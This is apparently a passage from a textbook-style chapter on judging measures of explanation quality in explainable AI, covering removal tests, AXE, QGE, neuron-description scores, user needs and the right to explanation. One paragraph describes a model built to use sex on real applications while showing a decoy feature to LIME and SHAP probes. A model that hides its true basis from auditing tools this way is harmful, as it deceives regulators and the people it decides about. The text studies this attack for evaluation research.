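A developer who rejects a template because 16% of its explanations refute themselves is assuming that this figure is a meaningful measure. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they use questionnaires and aptitude tests, because they can't observe a person's correct score directly. XAI researchers have adopted some of the standards that psychologists use to judge tests.

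### Five demands

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or changes a detail that should not matter. Suppose a removal test ranks heatmap A above heatmap B when it paints over pixels in grey, but B above A when it uses random colours. If there is no reason to prefer one fill over the other, neither ranking deserves much trust.

A measure is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough. For example, counting the letters in an explanation gives the same answer every time but doesn't show whether the explanation is true.

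Validity depends partly on content, or whether a measure covers everything it is meant to measure. A score for overall quality that combines only faithfulness and brevity, for example, leaves out whether anyone can follow the explanation. Validity also depends on whether the measure agrees with an outside criterion that matters in its own right and that researchers can observe separately, such as how well judges predict the model's behavior after reading its explanations.

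A measure must also separate good explanations from bad ones, which a checklist cannot do if every template gets all seven ticks. Finally, a designer should be able to raise the score only by improving the explanation. Robustness measures don't meet this requirement, because a template that always says "The score reflects your record" gets a perfect result.

### Controls that should score badly

Researchers can test much of a measure's reliability and validity without recruiting participants. They can repeat the measure with different settings, or apply it to a model simple enough that they know the correct explanation. They can also score deliberately bad explanations as controls.

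| Control | Court example |
|---|---|
| Random explanation | Attributions shuffled among age, charge and prior convictions |
| Reversed explanation | The least important feature ranked first and the most important last |
| Explanation of a different model | Attributions from a classifier with scrambled weights, presented as if they described the real one |
| Explanation of a different input | Iliana's counts attached to another defendant |

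A control must suit the property being measured. Shuffling attributions rightly leaves their entropy unchanged, because a random explanation can be as short as a correct one. Swapping explanations between defendants does not test the input-influence template, because that template gives everyone the same list of weights. A measure that gives all four controls lower scores has passed only an easy test, since real explanations are rarely as bad as random ones.

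### Early tests of heatmap measures

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested measures of faithfulness in this way. They trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs with four heatmap methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network. They scored all five with removal tests on 10,000 images, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

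When the program removed the most important pixels first, the heatmap method that scored best depended on the replacement colour. When it removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector's output contains no information about the model, but it scored well because it gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting the average colour over a patch of sky removes little that the network uses.

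Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different images led to the same ranking of methods, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any measure was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

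The low alphas are weaker evidence than the edge detector's success, because the calculation assumes that the ranking of heatmap methods should be the same for every image. But one method may work better on frogs and another on trucks, in which case even a perfect measure would produce different rankings. The study also used a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such measures can fail, rather than proof that they always do.

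Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, extended the idea to ten measures of several properties. They disturbed either the image or the network, sometimes enough to change the prediction and sometimes not. A measure should rank explanation methods as before after a small disturbance, and its scores should fall after a large one. The table gives some of their results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, averaged over the two kinds of disturbance.

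| Measure | Methods that kept their rank after a small disturbance | Scores that fell after a large one | Overall score (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a removal test) | 71% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation (another removal test) | 34% | 51% | 0.48 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 100% | 17% | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 92% | 11% | 0.54 |

Faithfulness Correlation did very poorly in the ImageNet test, which compared three explanation methods. A disturbance too small to change the prediction altered the measure's ranking of these methods about as much as a random shuffle, which would leave each method in its old place a third of the time.

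The pointing game becomes too easy when the object fills most of the photograph, because the brightest point of almost any heatmap then falls inside the outline. The test also put the pointing game at a disadvantage, because a pass-or-fail score often stays the same after a disturbance, which Hedström and colleagues count as a failure to react.

Hedström and colleagues' overall score lowers entropy's rating because it barely changes when the network is wrecked, although the explanation of a wrecked network may be just as simple as before. Part of the score is an average of p-values, which would be about 0.5 even if small disturbances caused only random changes in both directions. A faultless measure could therefore score about 0.88 instead of 1. Hedström and colleagues warn that their tests examine reliability and cannot establish validity, because nobody knows the correct explanation of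 a complex network.

### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, try to get closer to validity. They start from user research suggesting that a useful explanation helps people predict what the model will do, and they replace the person with a simple program. Their measure, AXE, works on feature attributions for tables of data:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for a case, ignoring plus and minus signs.
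2. Using only those features, find the k most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Let the model's predictions for those k cases vote on a prediction for this one.
4. Repeat for every case, and report how often the vote matches the model's actual prediction.

Suppose a model predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior convictions. If the explanation names convictions, the nearest cases have about the same number of convictions and nearly always the same prediction, so AXE is close to 1. If it names the charge, the nearest cases share only the charge. Their predictions will be mixed, and the vote will often be wrong. (A developer who programs this should leave the case itself out of its own neighbours, which the published algorithm does not spell out. With k = 1, a case with unique values would otherwise always match itself.)

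Rawal and colleagues justify the design with three principles that they think earlier measures break. First, the preferred explanation should be able to change from case to case, which is impossible if a program compares every explanation with one fixed list of the model's weights. Second, the preferred explanation should be able to change with the model, which rules out scoring heatmaps against a doctor's outline. Third, the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. The usual objection to removal tests is that their scores do.

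The last principle is the most useful and the most debatable. A lender could build a model that uses sex to decide real applications but uses a harmless decoy feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so these methods attribute its decisions to the decoy. Rawal and colleagues reproduced this attack in ten tests on lending and criminal justice data. AXE gave the truthful explanation the higher score every time, while one removal measure failed three of the tests and another failed seven. But someone who wants to know what a model would do with an unusual applicant needs an explanation that covers inputs outside the data, and AXE would not give it a higher score for that coverage.

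One weakness is that false explanations also score fairly high. Truthful explanations scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while explanations that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77, and those that named another feature the model ignored scored up to 0.79. A developer with only one explanation to judge could easily mistake 0.79 for a good score.

AXE assumes that the model uses any feature that predicts its output. As with ProPublica's regression on COMPAS, an explanation that named race could therefore score well even if the model never used race. AXE also has trouble with models whose predictions are unbalanced. If a model predicts "will not reoffend" for 90% of defendants, the neighbours' vote will usually match the model's prediction, whichever feature the explanation names.

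AXE ignores signs, so it gives "your four convictions lowered the score" the same mark as "your four convictions raised the score". It can also be noisy for a single case. Rawal and colleagues use five neighbours to score four explanations of one diabetes prediction at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so each score differs from the next by just one patient's prediction.

AXE can also be gamed. Rawal and colleagues object that a designer can build an explanation method that is optimal for a removal test by construction, but the same is true of AXE. A program could try each feature in turn and name whichever one makes the neighbours' vote match the model's output. With enough features to choose from, its AXE score would approach 1, even though its explanations would name different features for similar people and would not reflect how the model works.

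### QGE

A score of 0.47 on a removal test means little unless we know what other explanations of the same prediction would get. Researchers often compare an explanation with a random one, but a single random explanation may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use the reversed explanation instead. Their quality gap estimate is:

QGE = q(e) − q(e_rev)

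Here q is any existing measure, e is the explanation, and e_rev is the same explanation with its ranking reversed, so that the feature with the smallest attribution gets the largest, and so on. For example, attributions of 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4 become 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. In the earlier removal example, the correct ranking of prior convictions, age and charge scored 0.47 and its reverse scored 0.20, so QGE is 0.27 for the correct ranking and −0.27 for the reverse.

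The method assumes that an average explanation scores about halfway between an explanation and its reverse. This holds exactly when the effects of the features are additive, as they are in that example. The six possible rankings score 0.33 on average, the midpoint of 0.47 and 0.20.

It can fail when one feature can substitute for another, as in the earlier model that flags anyone who has more than three convictions or has been to prison. Suppose a defendant who meets both conditions has a risk of 0.8, and the risk falls to 0.2 only after the program has removed both features.

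| Ranking | Average drop | Average drop of the reverse | QGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions, prison, charge | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Convictions, charge, prison | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Charge, convictions, prison | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

A QGE of zero should indicate an average explanation, but no ranking has a lower average drop than the one in the middle row.

The approximation does fairly well on real data. Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible ranking of the features in two small datasets, with more than 3.6 million rankings for each case in the larger one. In that larger dataset, QGE ordered 85% of pairs of explanations the same way as the original measure. Comparing against random explanations took more than six random samples to do as well, whereas QGE needs one extra calculation. They also report that QGE values centre on zero, which is inevitable because every explanation's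 QGE cancels out that of its reverse.

QGE also made Pixel-Flipping more reliable. On small pictures of clothing, it reached 0.80 on Hedström and colleagues' overall score, while comparing with one random explanation reached 0.58. QGE made no difference for two measures of overlap with an outlined object. It helped little with Faithfulness Correlation, which varies so much from run to run that the reversed explanation is hardly more informative than a random one.

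QGE can't make an invalid measure valid. Eiras-Franco and colleagues count it as a success when QGE preserves the original measure's order, so if that measure ranks edge detectors highly, QGE will tend to do the same. QGE is useless for entropy, because an explanation and its reverse have the same entropy. It also does not apply to most of the court templates, since a statement like "93 of 151 matching people reoffended" contains no ranking to reverse.

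### Descriptions of units inside a neural network

Measures matter most where nobody can read all the explanations, as in the study of units inside neural networks. A unit may be a single artificial neuron, or it may come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers give a language model the texts that activate a unit most strongly, and the model writes a short description such as "plural nouns". The same model or another one then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the unit, and more accurate predictions earn the description a higher score.

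*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show how much the scoring formula matters. In it, a unit is active for pictures of pets, and the dataset has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall: active pictures that fit the description | Precision: fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
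| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description is "pet", "animal" has the same recall and "cat" has the same precision, so only the overlap score distinguishes "pet" from both. Researchers commonly check descriptions by showing people the pictures with the highest activation and asking whether the description fits, but this measures only recall.

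Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two controls. One deletes a random half of a correct description's list of matching inputs, which makes the description too narrow. The other doubles the original list by adding random inputs, which makes the description too broad. A sound measure should score both altered descriptions lower than the original. Of 18 measures, only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

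Most of the failures occur because few inputs activate the unit. If 10 inputs in 10,000 activate it, a description that fits those 10 and another 10 is still right about 99.9% of all inputs, so its accuracy hardly falls, but its overlap falls to 0.5. Sampling can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples, but it failed the test for broad descriptions when half the inputs were chosen from those that activate the unit most, a popular shortcut. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried the measures on units whose function they already knew, correlation was the best at separating right descriptions from wrong ones. It scored 0.88 out of 1, and the shortcut lowered this to 0.66.

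Researchers still use scores with this weakness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that neurons in a new type of language model are far more interpretable than those in a conventional one, with scores of 0.87 and 0.57. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to sort ten examples that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. The even split gives both kinds of example equal weight, as does balanced accuracy, which failed the test for broad descriptions. If a neuron responds to dogs and the examples that don't activate it are random texts, the description "animals" would score nearly perfectly, because few random texts mention animals. The score of 0.87 may therefore overstate how precise the descriptions are, although this doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

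### Random networks and unread descriptions

Other controls replace trained parts of the system with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built sparse autoencoders for language models whose weights had been randomised, so the models had learned little or nothing about language. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' units scored about as well as those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

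The scores are not necessarily worthless, because the descriptions may well be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks tend to respond to one word or a few, and "the word *bank*" is a correct and easily tested description of a unit that responds only to that word. Their control undermines the inference from "these units are easy to describe" to "these units show what the network has learned". It differs from attaching a random network's explanations to a trained one, a mismatch that any measure of faithfulness should detect.

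A more basic check is whether the score depends on the description at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test in which a language model reads a description and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. On Neuronpedia, a public site for such descriptions, the wrong examples had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on 500 units. The language models that read the descriptions had scored 0.84.

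That does not show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the clue, the one language model tested scored about the same. Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the description can get 0.97. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats every such rule on the same examples and falls to their level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. In one test that came close to this standard, on ordinary stretches of text, a scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the units' real activity when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

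A description that passes may still fit many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 units that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 units the label "plural nouns". A test that checks when a single unit is active can't detect this overlap, because the label may be correct for all 101. McCann suggests pairing each unit with similar ones and testing whether a judge can use the description to tell their texts apart. A label that fits both units equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet tried this with a language model as the judge.

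McCann's less demanding alternative is to divide a description's score by the number of units that share it. This would be easy to game, because an explainer could avoid the penalty by wording the same description differently for each unit, such as "plural nouns", "nouns in the plural" and "words for several things".

### The checklist and the self-refutation rate

The same demands apply to measures of explanation templates. Neither the goodness checklist nor the self-refutation rate does very well.

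| Demand | Goodness checklist | Self-refutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Unknown. XAITK still asks for data on it | Good if the settings are fixed, since a rerun gives the same rate. Another sample of 1,056 defendants could shift 16% by about two points, and a new threshold could shift it much more |
| Content | Partial. It covers detail, completeness and use, but no item asks whether the explanation is true | Narrow. It covers conflict between predictions and records, but not clarity or whether the model works as the wording suggests |
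| Outside criterion | Unproven. Ticks would have to predict what users can do | Unproven for users, although Jiang and colleagues' related trust score does help to find wrong predictions |
| Separating good from bad | Weak. A fluent but false rationale could get every tick | Mixed. The rate reacts to bad predictions but can miss badly chosen or missing cases |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak. A designer can write explanations to suit the seven items | Weak. Hiding the cases that disagree brings the rate to zero |

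Controls show what the rate can and can't detect. If the developer made the classifier predict at random, about half of its predictions would go against the majority of the matching people, and the rate would rise from 16% to about 50%. But if a bug gave each defendant the counts of another defendant with the same prediction, every judge would read about the wrong people and the rate would still be exactly 16%, because the bug would only rearrange the percentages.

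Dodge and Burnett's template that reports only agreeing cases is also a control, and a sound measure must rank it below the original. The self-refutation rate doesn't rank it lower, whether the developer takes the percentages from the text or from the records. The checklist may also fail, because a researcher who reads that 20 matching people also reoffended cannot know about the other 60 and may well tick "sufficiently complete".

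Coverage does mark the template down, but it would give the same low mark to a harmless abridgement. A developer could instead measure how far the text misstates the records:

gap(x) = |agreeing share in the text − agreeing share in the records|

For the defendant with 80 matches, the original template reports 25%, the same as in the records, so the gap is zero. The alternative implies 100%, a gap of 75 percentage points. If all 80 people had reoffended and the text mentioned only 20, the gap would correctly be zero. The average gap would also reveal the bug that swaps counts, unless the swapped percentages were equal.

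This measure also has a loophole, because the designer decides who counts as a match and could choose a definition that removes the people who disagree from both the text and the records. The developer would have to settle that definition before anyone calculates the gap, and preferably have someone else choose it.

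## What users need to understand

To check a measure against an outside criterion, a developer first has to decide what users should be able to do after reading an explanation. "Understand the model" is too vague to test, because it could mean listing the model's features, predicting its next output, or noticing a mistake. Researchers have described users' needs more precisely by the questions people ask, what they use explanations for, and the decisions they face.

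### Questions

*Measures for explainable AI* lists ten questions that lead people to want an explanation. The table matches them with the court templates and suggests how an observer could tell whether the user got an answer.

| Question | Court template that can answer it | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Input influence | The user can say which features raise the risk and which lower it |
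| What did it just do? | Input influence | The user can say what counted against this defendant |
| What will it do next? | Input influence, in part | The user can predict outputs for new defendants |
| What would it have done if x were different? | Sensitivity | The user can predict the output for an altered record |
| Why didn't it do z? | Sensitivity | The user can name a change that would have led to z |
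| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Case-based | The user can pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong |
| How do I use it? | None | The user can complete the task |
| What does it achieve? | None | The user can say what the system is for |
| How much effort will this take? | None | The user can estimate the time needed |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | None | The user knows how to overrule or report an error |

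The last four call for instructions or a complaints procedure, which no explanation of a prediction can replace.

*Measures for explainable AI* also gives the user's goal for each question, but several of these goals are feelings. The goal for "How does it work?" is to feel satisfied at having understood the system as a whole, and the goal for "What will it do next?" is to feel trust. A user could have both feelings and still fail the tests in the table.

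The list also omits the question a judge is most likely to ask, which is whether the model is right about this defendant. The case-based template comes closest to answering it. The demographic template matches none of the ten questions, because it describes people rather than the model.

### Uses

The same question can call for different answers depending on why someone asks it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people how important 12 qualities of explanations were for six uses, including improving a model, supporting a decision and auditing a model (for example, to check that it complies with the law).

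They surveyed 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as predicting reoffending, and rated each quality from 1 to 5 for each use. The workers considered only an investment adviser and did not rate the qualities for model improvement, because most had no experience of it. The workers first had to pass at least half of 12 short exercises on what the qualities meant.

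The table shows some of the experts' average ratings.

| Quality | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Open about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
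| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |

The importance of completeness varied most across uses, ranking last of the 12 qualities for supporting a decision but third for auditing. One expert explained that a person with a single decision to make rarely needs to understand the whole system, but does need to know how certain the prediction is. Faithfulness ranked near the top for every use. The experts and the workers disagreed about tailoring explanations to the individual, which averaged 3.14 among experts and 3.88 among workers.

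Both groups gave high ratings to explanations that convey uncertainty and state their own limits. Liao and colleagues point out that XAI researchers have paid little attention to either. The court template could do both by adding a confidence interval to its counts and stating that the model did not use the comparison.

These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, since nobody used an explanation for a task. The evidence that the order of the qualities depends on the use is modest (p = 0.038), and the published test statistic does not match the p-value. The type of application made no significant difference, but with about seven experts for each application, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

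Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A researcher would score an explanation method on each quality, multiply each score by the quality's importance for a given use, and add up the results. Which of two templates ranks higher can then depend on the use. Suppose the input-influence template scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, while the sensitivity template scores 0.3 and 0.9. With the experts' weights for these two qualities, input influence has the higher total for auditing (0.68 to 0.57), and sensitivity has a slightly higher total for supporting a decision (0.64 to 0.62).

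However, a weighted sum lets high scores for other qualities make up for a low score for faithfulness. Faithfulness has the largest weight of the 12 qualities for auditing, but that is only 11% of the total. An explanation that scored zero for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would get 89%. A developer who used this method would need to set a minimum score for faithfulness first.

### Decisions

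Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is worth the improvement it makes possible in a particular decision. To measure this, a researcher has to specify four things:

- the actions a person can take, such as releasing or supervising a defendant
- the possible states of the world, such as whether the defendant would reoffend if released
- the payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s
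- how often each state occurs together with each piece of information the person might have

A perfectly rational person with information V would choose the action with the highest expected payoff each time. The average result is:

R(V) = average over v of [ the largest value of E[u(a, s) | V = v] over all actions a ]

Here v is what the person learns in one case, such as a prediction, and E is the expected payoff given v. The value of adding an explanation Z is R(V and Z) − R(V).

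Suppose a judge must decide whether to supervise or release each of 80 defendants. Supervision has a payoff of 5. Release has a payoff of 10 if the defendant does not reoffend and 0 otherwise, so the judge should supervise anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. The defendants fall into three groups, which the judge cannot tell apart without help.

| Group | Defendants | Model's prediction | Would reoffend if released |
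|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Will reoffend | 3 (30%) |
| B | 30 | Will reoffend | 21 (70%) |
| C | 40 | Will not reoffend | 8 (20%) |

A judge who knows only the overall reoffending rate, 40%, should release everyone, for an average payoff of 6. With the model's predictions, the judge learns that 60% of the people in groups A and B together would reoffend. The judge supervises both groups and releases group C, which raises the average to 6.5.

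An explanation that reads "Prior convictions counted most towards this prediction" for everyone in groups A and B would be true, but it would not distinguish the two groups. The judge would still supervise both and the average would stay at 6.5, so the explanation would have no value for this decision.

If the judge instead sees how many matching people reoffended, and those counts reflect the true risks, the judge will release group A. The counts therefore raise the average payoff by 0.25, to 6.75. All of that gain comes from group A, whose explanations refute themselves. If no explanations refuted themselves, that would reflect well on the classifier, but the counts would never change this judge's decision. A template with a low self-refutation rate can therefore be less useful than one with a higher rate.

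Guo and colleagues prove that even the counts would not help an ideal judge, who has each defendant's record and knows how often people with that record reoffend. This judge would release group A anyway. The proof applies to any explanation that a program computes from the record and the prediction, because anyone who has both could compute it too. Such explanations can help only because real people do not infer everything they could from a record.

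The ideal judge is still useful as an upper limit. In the example, using the records fully raises the average payoff from 6 to 6.75. This gain of 0.75 depends on the decision, not on the explanation. If it were close to zero, a user study could hardly show that any explanation helped. Jessica Hullman recommends checking the size of this gain before testing explanations with people.

Guo and colleagues also apply the method to existing experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore not have come from what the real heatmaps showed. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo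 and colleagues calculate that these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments reflected. They think their method would have predicted this result, although they made the calculation after the experiment.

Someone still has to choose the payoffs, and judges may reasonably disagree about them. Suppose a second judge thinks supervision is worth 7.5 instead of 5 and therefore supervises anyone whose risk is above 25%. Counts that separate 30% from 70% are useless to this judge, who would supervise both groups. A different template might split group C into people with risks of 5% and 35%. The second judge would find that split useful, but the first would release both groups, so neither template is better for every judge. Guo and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Blackwell to define when one source of information is at least as good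 as another for all decisions. In many pairs of templates, neither will meet that definition.

### Explanations that people are owed

Some people want an explanation even when they have no decision to make. A defendant may want to know why a court has ordered supervision, even if an appeal is impossible. A reader who commented on Hullman's post argued that subjecting people to a black box fails to respect them, and that they may deserve an explanation even if it makes their decisions worse by the researcher's standard. For example, an AI adviser might correctly predict that a student will regret studying physics because the department mistreats women. If she learns the reason, she might enrol in protest.

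Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly. That would cover the student's case, because the researcher's payoffs left out something the student cares about, but not the case of the defendant, who has nothing to decide.

A person's claim to an explanation can still be specific enough to test. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a case in which a mobile operator, relying on an automated credit assessment, had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The scoring company told her that it had given certain data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

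The Court ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the system used, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

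The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both sound and easy to follow. A printout of every calculation would be too hard to follow, and the case-based template would be unsound if a company offered it as the explanation of a score. The sensitivity template comes close to what the Court said could be enough, but it gives no explanation when no single change would flip the prediction.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR leaves most criminal justice to a separate directive. *Recital 61* of the EU's AI Act also says that a human must make the final decision in court. A defendant would be more likely to rely on the Act's *Article 86*, which gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the Act's listed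 high-risk uses, which include tools that predict reoffending for criminal courts, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page.

Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify these tools as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it is doubtful whether a defendant could use the right before then. The article doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

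A developer could test for this by showing people explanations of decisions about them, then asking which of their details the system used, what would have changed the result and what they would dispute. Neither law specifies how many people would have to answer correctly.

### One model and three users

Dodge and colleagues' classifier, which uses race, shows how much the ranking of templates can depend on the user. Suppose the developer wants to stop it from using race, a judge wants to know whether to rely on its predictions, and a defendant wants to know why it predicted they would reoffend. These three users might rank the four templates as follows, where 1 is best.

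| Template | Developer | Judge | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input influence | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Case-based | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Demographic | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The developer can see the weight on race in the input-influence list. Sensitivity explanations reveal the effect of race only for the 23 people whose prediction would flip if only their race changed. The case-based template doesn't show the effect of race, because everyone in a matching group has the same race. The demographic template could mislead the developer, since it shows reoffending rates by race even when the model ignores race.

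The judge learns most from the case-based counts, which are evidence about whether a prediction is right. Sensitivity explanations help when they show that a prediction depends on something improper, but they rarely do. For Iliana, whose prediction would flip if only her race changed, the judge might well find the sensitivity explanation most useful. The input-influence template is the least useful because it gives every defendant the same list of weights, which doesn't help the judge tell good predictions from bad ones.

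The sensitivity template gives the defendant the most direct answer, and the list of what counted for and against them gives the next most direct. The other two templates describe what other people did, although counts such as 2 out of 8 would give the defendant grounds to object.

These rankings come from reasoning about what each template contains, and a study with real users could overturn them. If they are right, averaging them would put the sensitivity template first. But a court that used it for everyone would leave the judge without the counts and make the developer piece together the effect of race from 23 separate explanations. The three users agree only that the sensitivity and case-based templates are both better than the demographic one. This justifies dropping the demographic template, but not choosing one of the other three for everyone.

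## Whether measures predict what users gain

A score that a program can calculate in seconds would be very useful if templates with higher scores helped people more. To test this, researchers compare the scores with results from people given the same explanations. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. Few studies have done this. Some asked people for their opinion of the explanations, while others tested what people could do with them.

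### Scores based on reference explanations

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied programs on the public HotpotQA leaderboard. Each program gets a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and returns an answer along with the sentences that support it, which serve as the explanation. One question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. A good explanation needs a sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the Kalahari's area. One program answered correctly and included the first sentence, but replaced the second with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi.

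The leaderboard compares the chosen sentences with the ones people picked. Here, half of the chosen sentences match people's picks (precision), and half of people's picks were chosen (recall), so F1, which combines the two, is also 0.5. The explanation gets this score even though a reader can't use it to check the answer.

The researchers took ten real programs from the leaderboard and made five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. They recruited 75 online workers, five for each program, and each worker saw 25 questions. The workers rated whether each explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the program found it.

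Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares the programs two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the score and the ratings put three quarters of the pairs in the same order. For bell-shaped data, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.7, so a tau "below 0.5" can mean somewhat stronger agreement than it may seem. The scores for answers did better than the scores for explanations, and clearly went together with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. The combined score that ranks the leaderboard did not group with any human rating.

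That combined score also seemed to track the ratings less well over time. Among programs submitted within the same twelve months, its correlation with the ratings was moderately positive at first and later fell, in some cases below zero. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. They may be right, but there were only ten real programs, and each twelve-month window must have included only some of them. If the later programs also had scores close to one another, the correlation would have fallen even without anyone aiming for the score.

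Schuff and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. Kayser and colleagues (2021) compared ten automatic scores with people's ratings of written explanations for answers about images, and the strongest correlation was 0.29. Clinciu and colleagues (2021) did the same with 11 scores for explanations of a type of statistical model, and the strongest correlation was 0.39. People's ratings of the clarity and informativeness of those explanations correlated with each other at 0.82, so the ratings were not just noise.

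### Heatmap scores and what people could do

Two studies from 2021 gave people a task instead of asking for their opinion. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people and 11 experts judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Most also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label.

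The researchers scored the heatmaps against boxes that people had drawn around the object, using the pointing game and two measures of overlap. The correlations between these scores and the lay participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

These figures compare images explained by the same method, and they show that a photograph with a well-placed heatmap was not much easier to judge than one with a badly placed heatmap. They can't show whether methods with better average scores help people more, because only two methods were scored. Each image also received few answers. About 30 people used each kind of explanation, and each answered 30 questions drawn from 450 images, so a typical image had about two answers per kind of explanation. With two answers, an image's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and this noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

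The same study offers a more informative comparison, with a control group that saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. This group judged 72.1% of the everyday photographs correctly, compared with 72.6% for people with Grad-CAM, a popular method that does use the classifier, and 72.4% for people with no heatmap. Grad-CAM gave almost no benefit here, so a measure of how well it describes the classifier could hardly have predicted one.

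*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding more directly. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap can reveal the answer without helping anyone understand how the model works.

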